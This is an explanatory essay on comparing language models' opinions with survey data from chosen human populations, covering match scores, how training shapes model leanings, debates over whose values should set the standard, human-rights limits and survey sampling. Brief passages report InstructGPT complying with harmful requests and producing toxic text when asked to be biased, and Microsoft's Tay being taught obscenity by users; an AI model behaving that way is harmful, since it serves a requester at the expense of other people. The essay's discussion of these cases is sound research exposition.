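# Comparing language models with human opinion, and choosing which humans to compare them with

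## What is compared when a model is said to match human values

Researchers and developers often report how closely a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, agrees with "human" values. Most use a method borrowed from opinion polling, in which they ask the model survey questions, compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions, and calculate a score for how close the two are. The people whose answers are used for comparison are the reference population. Populations disagree, so the score depends on which one the researcher picks.

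Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave a model from the AI company Anthropic a question from an international survey: if you had to choose, which is more important, a good democracy or a strong economy? The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. Among human respondents, 41.2 percent in the United States chose the economy, 48.67 percent in Turkey and 83.08 percent in Russia. The model's answer, democracy, was therefore shared by at most 59 percent of respondents in the United States and 17 percent in Russia.

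Newer models may well answer differently, but people are split on other questions too. The World Values Survey (WVS), which research teams have repeated in waves since 1981, asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers more than 60 countries. In that wave, 52 percent of Chinese respondents answered 1 and 39 percent of Americans answered 10, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026).

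Researchers usually compare opinion distributions rather than single answers. An opinion distribution is the share of a population, or of a model's answers, that falls on each option of a question. For people, researchers count survey responses, usually with weights that correct for groups the pollsters reached too often or too rarely. For a model, they use the probability it assigns to each option, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik, a Polish model, the question about God and told it to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. In the survey, 37 percent of such men answered 10 and the rest were spread across the scale. The model answered 5 about 90 percent of the time. Any one of those men might answer 5, so a single answer would not show how badly the model's distribution misrepresents the group.

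A match score measures how close two opinion distributions are. For a question with two options, a simple score is 1 minus the difference between the shares choosing a given option in each distribution. If we treat the democracy question as having two options, the Anthropic model scores 0.60 against the United States, 0.53 against Turkey and 0.18 against Russia. The model's answers are the same in all three comparisons.

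### Where a model's leanings come from

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, its developers adjust it until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. A model that predicts well what web pages say about religion has also learned some of what their writers think about it, weighted roughly by how much each of them writes. Those writers are not a representative sample of humanity. For example, most of the pretraining text of the model that Durmus and colleagues studied was in English.

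Developers then train the model to be useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Paid contractors, called labelers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from about 33,000 such prompts to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model generated more outputs and was trained to raise the scores the reward model gave them. These last two stages are preference training, which is any training after pretraining that uses people's judgments of answers, or a model built from those judgments, to steer the model. The best-known variety is reinforcement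 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Written principles are another source. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a short list of principles, which a model uses to criticise and rank answers. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had all of these influences. Its human feedback came mainly from North Americans, while its principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included considering perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

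How much each stage of training contributes to a model's stances is still partly an open question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small models through training and classified the stance of their free-text answers to 550 questions on contested topics. Most of the change in stance happened early in supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, one model trained on real chatbot conversations became far more neutral (the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38) within about the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was trained on synthetic instructions instead, it became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Standard preference training then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets take nearly the same stances. When the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values, preference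 training also shifted the model's stances.

Models can also exaggerate the mix of opinions in their training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10. On the questions covered by the training, the models generally leaned further than their data. For example, a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would side with Democrats on more than 70 percent of the questions. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but not the lean itself. Both experiments used models of at most about eight billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how leanings arise than of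 how large those leanings are in today's commercial systems.

### Matching opinion, satisfying preferences, behaving well

Someone who says that a model "matches human values" may mean any of three things:

- The model states the opinions that a population holds.
- The model behaves as that population wants it to behave.
- The model behaves well.

People's own opinions can easily differ from what they want a chatbot to say. A Russian respondent who puts the economy before democracy may still want a chatbot to set out both sides, or to avoid politics and help with a task such as writing a cover letter. The survey did not measure these preferences, so a model could reproduce the distribution of Russian answers exactly and still annoy most Russians who used it.

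InstructGPT gives some evidence that a model can get better at satisfying people's preferences without getting better at matching their opinions. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, 85 percent of the time. But *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with human feedback tended to match the opinions of the American public less well than models without that training. The comparison is imperfect because the preferences came from a few dozen contractors and the opinions from a national panel, but a developer who took the labelers' approval as a sign of agreement with the public would have been misled.

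A model that satisfies people's preferences can still behave badly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of InstructGPT was that it usually did what the user asked even when this could lead to harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out that AI researchers have proposed aligning systems with people's instructions, intentions or preferences, and that each of these can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status. A car that acted on this view would match local opinion and might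 well satisfy local preferences, but Gabriel and Ghazavi consider the view hard to justify.

A match score compares two opinion distributions, so it directly measures only whether the model states a population's opinions. It doesn't measure what the respondents would want from a machine or whether their opinions are defensible. A claim about behaviour based on a high score needs a further premise, for instance that people want a model that shares their views, or that a model's choice among listed options predicts what it does in a long conversation. Such premises may hold in some settings, but they need their own evidence. Santurkar and colleagues note that a closer match can be undesirable, as with racist views, or impossible, as with matching Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues,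 2026) likewise calls high scores "strong" only as a description, and takes no position on whether a model ought to have them.

Many papers, including one by Santurkar and colleagues, add to the confusion by calling the match score "alignment". In AI safety, the word has the wider meaning of making an AI system act as people intend or value. Someone who reads that "the model is 80 percent aligned with Canadians" will almost certainly take it to mean more than anyone measured, so "match score" is the safer name.

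### How the question arose

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose preferences had shaped their own system, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" They had hired about 40 contractors as labelers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers also influenced the result by writing the labelers' instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, since their prompts made up most of the training data, and OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences.

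A year later, Santurkar and colleagues investigated this worry by putting 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models. They compared the answers with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it. On their account, a model has a separate alignment score for each group, such as Democrats or people over 65, rather than a single degree of human alignment, and no amount of training will bring all the scores to the maximum. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach beyond the United States with 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey.

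The same year, the psychologists Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* that technical reports and academic papers were describing models as "human-level" or "human-like" as if humans were psychologically alike. Cross-cultural psychologists had long made the same criticism of their own field, which drew most of its samples from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. People in these societies are, by world standards, unusually individualistic and trusting of strangers. Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 WVS respondents from 65 nations and found that GPT's responses were less similar to those from nations culturally more distant from the United States. They concluded that anyone who calls a model's responses human-like has to specify which humans.

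### The choices in a comparison

A comparison depends on more than which humans are chosen. Czolgowski and Iyasele acknowledge that a different metric, survey or population would have led to different conclusions about which models are biased. Each comparison involves six choices, and it helps to consider them in order.

A comparison first needs a population, such as the adults of a country, the speakers of a language, the supporters of a party or the expected users of a product. It then needs data to represent that population, and the data may fit poorly. Poland does not appear in wave 7 of the WVS, so Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks in place of Poles. Data can also go out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models with two decades of WVS results for 40 countries, and found that the models placed countries close to their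 latest surveyed positions but tended to lag several years behind them.

A model's default answers are the ones it gives when nothing in the prompt names a country, group or viewpoint. Steering means changing its answers by naming a group, giving examples or switching language. Small differences in how a model is steered can change how closely it matches people's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues measured the average distance between GPT-5.4's answers and those of a country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.336 with a prompt stating that the user came from the country, 0.313 when the model was instructed to answer as a person from there, and 0.270 when it was instructed to predict such a person's answer.

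Even the tone of a prompt affects where a model falls on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map places countries on two axes, using ten survey items that include the importance of God, trust in other people and national pride. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found that replacing a neutral prompt with a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.11.

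Researchers also choose how to score the match. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal". Some measures ignore the order of the options, so they rate a model that answers "a fair amount" as no closer than one that answers "not at all".

When the reference population contains groups or countries that disagree, the researcher also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's or countries' preferences into one collective answer or ranking. In the democracy question, the choice of rule reverses the result. If the researcher averages the shares from the United States, Turkey and Russia, "a strong economy" wins with 57.7 percent. If each country instead gets one vote, cast for the economy only if a majority of its people chose it, the economy loses by two to one.

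The last choice is how to use the result. Santurkar and colleagues intend their scores to help developers and users notice whom a model represents badly, and warn against optimising for them indiscriminately. Czolgowski and Iyasele did use their results for training, fine-tuning Bielik on survey answers from the five demographic profiles it had matched worst. Its average error fell by 16.8 percent, but the five worst-matched profiles changed from Americans, mostly elderly, to elderly Chinese.

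## Deciding whose values set the standard

A researcher who only wants to describe a model can compare it with any population, as long as they tell readers which one. The choice of population becomes an ethical one when a developer uses the comparison to decide how the model should behave, because that population's opinions then become the target for a model that also affects other people, whether or not they use it.

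### Seven possible populations

A developer can most easily consult its own staff. They know the system best, and they can refuse to build in a popular but cruel view. But nobody outside the company chose them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The profession is also heavily male, so its views are unlikely to be typical.

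Paid annotators, such as the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT, have an advantage over survey respondents because they judge what the model actually writes, but their employer usually tells them what to judge. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators mostly answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. Their answers therefore reflect the developer's standard much more than their own preferences. They may also apply that standard badly. If most of them miss antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgments will probably produce some. A developer can reduce this risk by hiring annotators from the groups a harm affects, who tend to know more about it, but must then decide which groups those are.

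Users have a more direct claim, since they rely on the answers and know what they need them for. But a model can serve its users at other people's expense. For example, a chatbot that writes convincing fake reviews does what its user wants but misleads their readers. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a similar distinction between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine a recommendation system that is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Its developer built it to keep people on a social network and carries on after finding that it is making politics more polarised.

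In a democracy, the citizens of the developer's country can elect a government that regulates the company, so they have some power to enforce their opinions. This is a good reason to consult them about a model available only in that country, but a much weaker one for a chatbot used worldwide, since a Kenyan user of an American chatbot has no vote in American elections.

A developer could instead adapt the model to the values of each country's citizens. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds this appealing because people would live under principles they had endorsed. His most serious objection is that a practice can have wide support in a country and still oppress some of its people. He also worries that countries with decent but different values would come into conflict, and that AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet, which has kept much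 of its original design despite governments' efforts to localise it.

Counting all living adults equally would avoid favouring any country, but it would let large populations outvote small ones on matters that mainly concern the small ones, such as how a chatbot talks about a minority religion. Including more people would not necessarily make the resulting values kinder, either. A designer might want to exclude violent psychopaths, for example, but would then have to define who they are, and Baum notes that ideas of madness have changed greatly over time.

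The widest group whose values could set the standard is everyone the model affects, including children and people not yet born. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, their date of birth doesn't seem to matter. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Excluding children may do little harm if their parents look after their interests, but people generally care less about distant generations than about their own children.

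Nobody can ask future people for their views, so someone has to speak for them. There could be so many of them that the choice of spokesperson could decide the whole outcome. Gabriel suggests adopting the principle that future people matter, rather than relying on the living to care about them. That protects their interests without pretending to know their opinions. Baum asks the same question about animals and AI systems. If AI systems had a vote, anyone could win by making enough copies of one.

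Consulting only a narrow group is harder to justify the more the model affects people outside it. A company that makes a tutoring program for Polish schools can reasonably start with Polish parents, teachers and pupils. But a general chatbot released worldwide has no such obvious group, and a high match score with any one country does little to justify the company's choices elsewhere.

### Three decisions that a vote cannot make for itself

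Baum argues that letting an AI system learn society's values for itself doesn't free designers from choosing whose values to use, because they have to make three decisions before the learning starts. They decide who counts (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation).

One of his examples is the default setting of a self-driving car. Driving fast saves the passengers time, while driving economically pollutes less, and one study he cites found that a car's programming can change its energy efficiency by 13 percent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company has to choose a default for a town of 100 drivers, where 40 ride in its self-driving cars and 60 still drive themselves. The company first counts only the riders, looks at which setting they choose, and gives each rider one vote. The fast setting wins. Each of the remaining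 rows changes only one of these decisions.

| Decision changed | Who counts | How the company finds their views | How it combines them | Fast | Economical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 riders | Observed driving choices | One vote each | 30 | 10 |
| Standing | All 100 drivers | Observed driving choices | One vote each | 40 | 60 |
| Measurement | 40 riders | Questionnaire on how cars ought to drive | One vote each | 15 | 25 |
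| Aggregation | 40 riders | Observed driving choices | One vote per trip | 60 | 80 |

In the second row, 50 of the 60 people who drive themselves do so economically, which reverses the result. In the third, half of the riders who choose the fast setting say that cars ought to drive economically. In the last, the 10 riders who choose the economical setting travel eight times a week, while the 30 who choose the fast setting travel twice.

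Real measurements can differ even more than this. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a gain if it comes later. The rates ran from minus 6 percent, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the methods. An AI system that learned from these people how much to value the future could end up with almost any discount rate.

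The per-trip rule also has a real counterpart in Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Tay learned from its exchanges with Twitter users, so the people who wrote to it most had the most influence. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene, though many other people did not want this. Giving each person one vote might have prevented it, but that rule also has problems. Some people refuse to trade off some of their values at all. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, a system that weighs views by their strength would have to give both infinite weight.

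Some theorists hope to escape these inconsistencies by measuring what people would want if they had thought the matter through. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is for a very capable AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Baum doubts that more reflection reliably gives better values. He points to the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, a view that would end humanity with the present generation if everyone acted on it. Designers would also have to decide whether to imagine people reflecting alone or together, and for how long.

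A vote can't settle these matters, because it needs voters, a ballot and a counting rule before it begins. A later vote can change the rules, but only under the rules already in force. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. People can also exploit the rules once they know them. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone might even try to change who makes up a society, through means such as fertility policy or genocide.

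Baum concludes that the case for building AI on society's combined views is weak, and that designers who simply choose an ethical theory face many of the same decisions. A utilitarian, for example, also has to decide whether future people count. But he accepts that designers impose their own views less when they consult people, which seems important. A developer that asks 10,000 people in 50 countries imposes less than one that asks nobody, even if it chooses the method itself. His argument does rule out the claim that a developer can be neutral by following public opinion. Researchers who compute match scores make the same three decisions when they choose a survey, treat the answers as people's values and decide how much weight to give each country.

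### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues against looking for the correct moral theory and using it as the standard. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory contains the whole truth, and even if one did, its supporters could not convince everyone else. Here he relies on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who have reasonable grounds for rejecting it. Gabriel agrees, though, that opinion alone can't show what is right. People may be mistaken, so a developer can't make a model ethical just by copying them.

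Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different outlooks could accept as fair. They need to agree only about how AI should behave, not about morality in general, and they can have different reasons for agreeing. One person may support a ban on AI-assisted torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because torture causes suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

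One way to find such principles is to look for those that already have support across cultures. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which scholars have justified using African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and, a little less certainly, that they would want humans to be able to control it. They might also object to large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of this principle, an AI system would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

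The last option is to let people decide. Developers could combine everyone's preferences continuously, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which a later section explains, limits what any such method can do. Gabriel sees more promise in voting and public debate, partly because they can make a principle legitimate by getting people to actually endorse it, while a philosopher's argument can only show that they should.

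### Norms negotiated for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share much of this view but find doing what is morally right too abstract a goal to build into a machine. They propose that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, which they say include not assuming it knows what the user wants, leaving hard personal choices to the user, not manipulating people's values and refusing to harm others.

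Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly criticize the idea that AI should satisfy everyone's preferences, added together. Its supporters often cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which a later section covers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the preferences developers collect may not measure what anyone cares about. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes, their answers are good evidence of what would please them, but the survey leaves out the writers. Giving copyright holders a veto might be fairer.

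They also doubt that anyone could or would build a system that served all of humanity's preferences. It would have to infer what billions of people want and then plan for all of them, which is at least as hard as running a centrally planned economy. The companies able to attempt it answer to investors and their own governments, so they have little incentive to be impartial. Norms require less agreement, since people can agree that a chatbot should keep medical information private without agreeing on how to rank every possible state of the world.

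If this is right, surveys of general opinion often contain the wrong questions for deciding how a model should behave. Researchers would need to ask people how a chatbot should respond when, say, a user asks whether democracy matters more than a strong economy. People who would answer the user's question in opposite ways might well agree on how the chatbot should respond.

### Who negotiates, and what happens if they fail

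Both proposals depend on an agreement that people reach, or at least could reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for all relevant stakeholders to take part, which raises the question of standing again, since someone has to decide who is relevant. The stakeholders also have very unequal power. A developer has the model, the money and the option of releasing it without an agreement, while most users have none of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that a fair agreement must leave everyone better off than they were at a fair starting point, or must rest on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement rules out a deal dictated by the stronger side but leaves open who would enforce it.

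Past attempts are not very encouraging. Gabriel discusses a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words had different meanings in different documents. Someone who thinks fairness means unbiased procedures will want a different system from someone who thinks it depends on who ends up better off. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel accepts that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

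If real negotiations are too narrow, one can ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, and both papers allow for this. This approach can include children and future people, who can't take part in real negotiations. But someone has to work out what the imagined negotiators would agree to, and experts disagree. Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance to argue that everyone's welfare should have equal weight in a sum, while Gabriel expects people behind the veil to give some priority to the worst-off. These two rules can lead to quite different systems.

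Sometimes there will be no agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this often matters little, because groups can each run their own AI system if its effects on outsiders are small, losing only the benefits of cooperating. Disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system harms others, and for that case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer only the hope that the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They add that a single ranking of everyone's preferences would be even harder to agree on. This is a good argument against aggregation, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that has to answer people before any agreement is reached. If talks fail, the developer's existing default stays in place, and a developer that likes its default has little reason to compromise. Gabriel would turn to democratic procedures, but he admits that choosing a voting method brings back the problems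 of social choice. It would at least help if negotiators settled in advance what the model will do if they can't agree.

### Human rights as a limit

Any population a developer chooses may hold some opinions that no model should adopt. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91 percent of respondents said it never is, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A model that closely matched opinion in Tajikistan would usually treat wife-beating as at least partly justifiable.

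One response is for the developer to follow the population's views only where they are compatible with a human-rights charter. This protects people whom a majority could otherwise outvote, but it leaves much undecided. Gabriel notes that rights against violence have wide support but rule out only certain actions, whereas rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so developers have to work out what those rights require of a chatbot.

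Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models that are less WEIRD conflict with human rights more often. They put questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey to five models, all now old. They measured how similar each model's answers were to those of people in each country, and whether the similarity tended to be greater for countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich or democratic. Three models then checked each answer for violations of any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged one.

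The first row below shows how strongly a country's closeness to a model was related to its being Western, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). The other rows show the percentage of the model's answers that the judges found violated each charter.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to Western countries | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
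| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. The gaps for Qwen and BLOOM both fall in that range only when the models are compared with GPT-4, and only under two of the four charters. Qwen's rate is 2.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4's under the Universal Declaration and 2.5 points higher under the African charter, and BLOOM's is 3.7 and 2.1 points higher. When the comparison is with GPT-3.5, which the researchers consider the most WEIRD of the five models, the gaps under the Universal Declaration shrink to 0.1 points for Qwen and 1.7 for BLOOM. BLOOM did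 slightly better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did well, but that could have many causes, and five models are too few to show that cultural variety leads to more rights violations.

The judging adds more doubt. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so three of the five models helped to grade their own answers. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert to settle disagreements, and found that the judges were right 91 percent of the time. But if about 14 percent of those answers were violations, as in the full results, a judge that never found any would have been right 86 percent of the time, only five points lower. Some verdicts are also odd. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges classified this as a violation of political rights, even though the answer describes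 an abuse without endorsing it.

The survey responses are better evidence of a conflict than the models' answers. One statement said that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. According to the study, Kenyans were the most likely to give the answer the judges had marked as a violation, and New Zealanders the least. A developer that moves a model towards the opinions of some less WEIRD countries will therefore run into conflicts with the charters, though this study doesn't show how many. Staying close to Western opinion doesn't reliably prevent such conflicts either, since GPT-3.5 also agreed with the statement.

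An obvious objection is that the charters also reflect the values of the people who wrote them. The United Nations had only 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and colonial powers still ruled most of Africa. Zhou and colleagues reply that African, Asian and Latin American states were among the Declaration's supporters, and they included the regional charters to reflect other traditions. The African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the Arab and Southeast Asian charters give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. But governments negotiated all of them, and a government may poorly represent the people it rules, particularly those it mistreats.

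The objection is strongest where the charters differ, because a developer then has to choose between them and defend its choice. The charters broadly agree on dignity and equality, so the objection is weaker there. It also matters whom a right protects. A woman in Tajikistan whose husband beats her has at least as much reason as the people who wrote the Universal Declaration to want a chatbot to respect it.

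## Choosing data to stand for the population

Tajikistan's answers on wife-beating come from a tiny fraction of its roughly ten million people. For a country of that size, World Values Survey rules call for a sample as informative as 1,200 randomly chosen adults. How well so small a sample represents the population depends much more on how the survey team selected people than on how many it selected.

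### How a sample comes to represent a country

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody's chance is zero. If a complete list of adults exists, researchers can draw names from it. Usually none does, so they draw districts at random, then households within those districts, then one adult from each household. Neither the interviewer nor the respondent decides who takes part. If everyone selected agrees to answer, the sample differs from the population only by luck, and statisticians can work out how much luck to allow for. When opinion on a question is evenly split, the usual margin of error for n respondents is

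1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The margin of error for a survey of 1,200 people is 2.8 percentage points, whether they live in Tajikistan or China. It is much wider for subgroups. If only 100 respondents fit a profile, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the margin for that group is almost 10 points, so a model could describe these men perfectly and still appear wrong about them.

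Neighbours tend to think alike, so 1,200 interviews in a few dozen villages give a less precise estimate of national opinion than 1,200 interviews spread across the country. The WVS therefore sets its targets as effective sample sizes, meaning the number of randomly chosen people who would give equally precise results. The target is 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China and the United States.

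Samples also over-represent some groups and under-represent others. Suppose half of a country's adults live in the countryside, but only 300 of 1,000 respondents do. If 60 percent of the rural respondents and 40 percent of the urban ones agree with a statement, the raw share who agree is 46 percent. To correct for the imbalance, researchers give each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each rural respondent then counts as 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 people and each urban one as 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and the share who agree rises to 50 percent. The unequal weights reduce precision, so the result is about as reliable as one from an unweighted sample of 840 people.

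Weights can correct only for traits that the survey team has measured. If devout villagers refuse interviews more often than other villagers, counting each villager 1.67 times still leaves the devout underrepresented. Researchers who compare models with survey data don't always use the weights. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) gives a formula for each country's opinion distribution that counts every respondent equally. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) uses the same survey and applies its weights.

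People without an opinion can also drop out of the data. According to the World Values Survey questionnaire, interviewers record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it. Liu and colleagues then divide the number of people who chose an option by the number who chose any listed option. If a third of a country had no view on a question, the country's opinion distribution would describe only the other two thirds.

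Some people could never be selected. The World Values Survey (WVS) aims to cover adults who have lived in a private household in the country for at least six months, whatever their nationality. This leaves out prisoners, long-term hospital patients and soldiers in barracks. The WVS team in Russia, for example, listed prisons, hospitals and military settlements among its exclusions. The list that a team samples from can exclude more people. The New Zealand team used the electoral roll, which contains only citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign nurse on a two-year visa belonged to the target population but could not appear in the sample.

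### Whether a question means the same everywhere

The WVS organisers write a master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Each national team then has it translated into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks, and the organisers check the translations before the interviews start. Speakers of less widely spoken languages have to answer in a more widely spoken one. Liu and colleagues' list of questionnaire languages includes only Swahili for Kenya and only Persian for Iran.

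A faithful translation can still measure something different. Asked whether most people can be trusted, one person may think of relatives and neighbours and another of strangers in a city. Survey researchers say that a set of questions has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. They often write the relation between attitude and answer as

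answer = a + b × attitude + error

Here a is the answer people start from, and b is how much their answers change with the attitude. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as income, in each. To compare the countries' average attitudes, they also need a to be the same.

Suppose that people in two countries are equally devout, averaging 5 on a true scale of devotion, and that b is 1 in both. In the first country, politeness requires an emphatic answer to any question about God, so a is 3 there and 1 in the second. The average answers will be 8 and 6. A researcher will conclude that the first country is more religious, and a model that answers 8 will seem to reflect that country's level of devotion when it reflects only the polite way of answering there.

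To test for invariance, researchers ask several questions about one attitude and check whether the answers are related the same way in each country. They can't run this test on a single question, but most match scores compare a model with people one question at a time. A low score for a distant country may therefore partly reflect how people there use the answer scale.

Two surveys of people may not rank countries the same way on an attitude. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained versions of a small model to reflect the preferences of 16 countries, as measured by the Global Preferences Survey, and compared them with answers from the World Values Survey. They could not establish whether people's answers in the two surveys ranked the countries alike on trust. If the rankings differ, a model that matches one survey will not match the other. The researchers add that a correlation between two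 surveys would not prove that the questions are invariant.

The way a survey team collects answers also matters, because people tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than on a form. In most countries, WVS interviewers met respondents face to face. The exceptions include Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, where most or all respondents answered online, by post or by telephone, and New Zealand, where the team sent questionnaires by post. Most of the exceptions are rich Western countries, so some of the apparent difference between Western and other opinion may come from the use of forms rather than interviewers. This is very unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between New Zealand and Tajikistan on wife-beating, but it could easily account for a few points.

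### The sources in use

The table compares the data that researchers most often use, or could use, to represent people. The details of the American panel come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the size and dates of Pew's latest international survey come from News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026).

| Source | Covers | Leaves out | Dates of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
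| Pew's American Trends Panel | Adults in the United States (3,507 in the survey of March 2026) | People without a home address or unwilling to join a panel | Regular surveys, this one from 23 to 29 March 2026 |
| Pew's Global Attitudes survey | 42,151 adults in 36 countries | All other countries | 8 February to 13 May 2026 |
| WVS wave 7 | Adults in private households in 64 countries and territories, or 66 in later data | France, Italy, Poland, and all but four countries of sub-Saharan Africa | 2017 to 2022 |
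| WVS merged with the European Values Study | The WVS countries and more of Europe | Most of sub-Saharan Africa | 2017 to 2021 |
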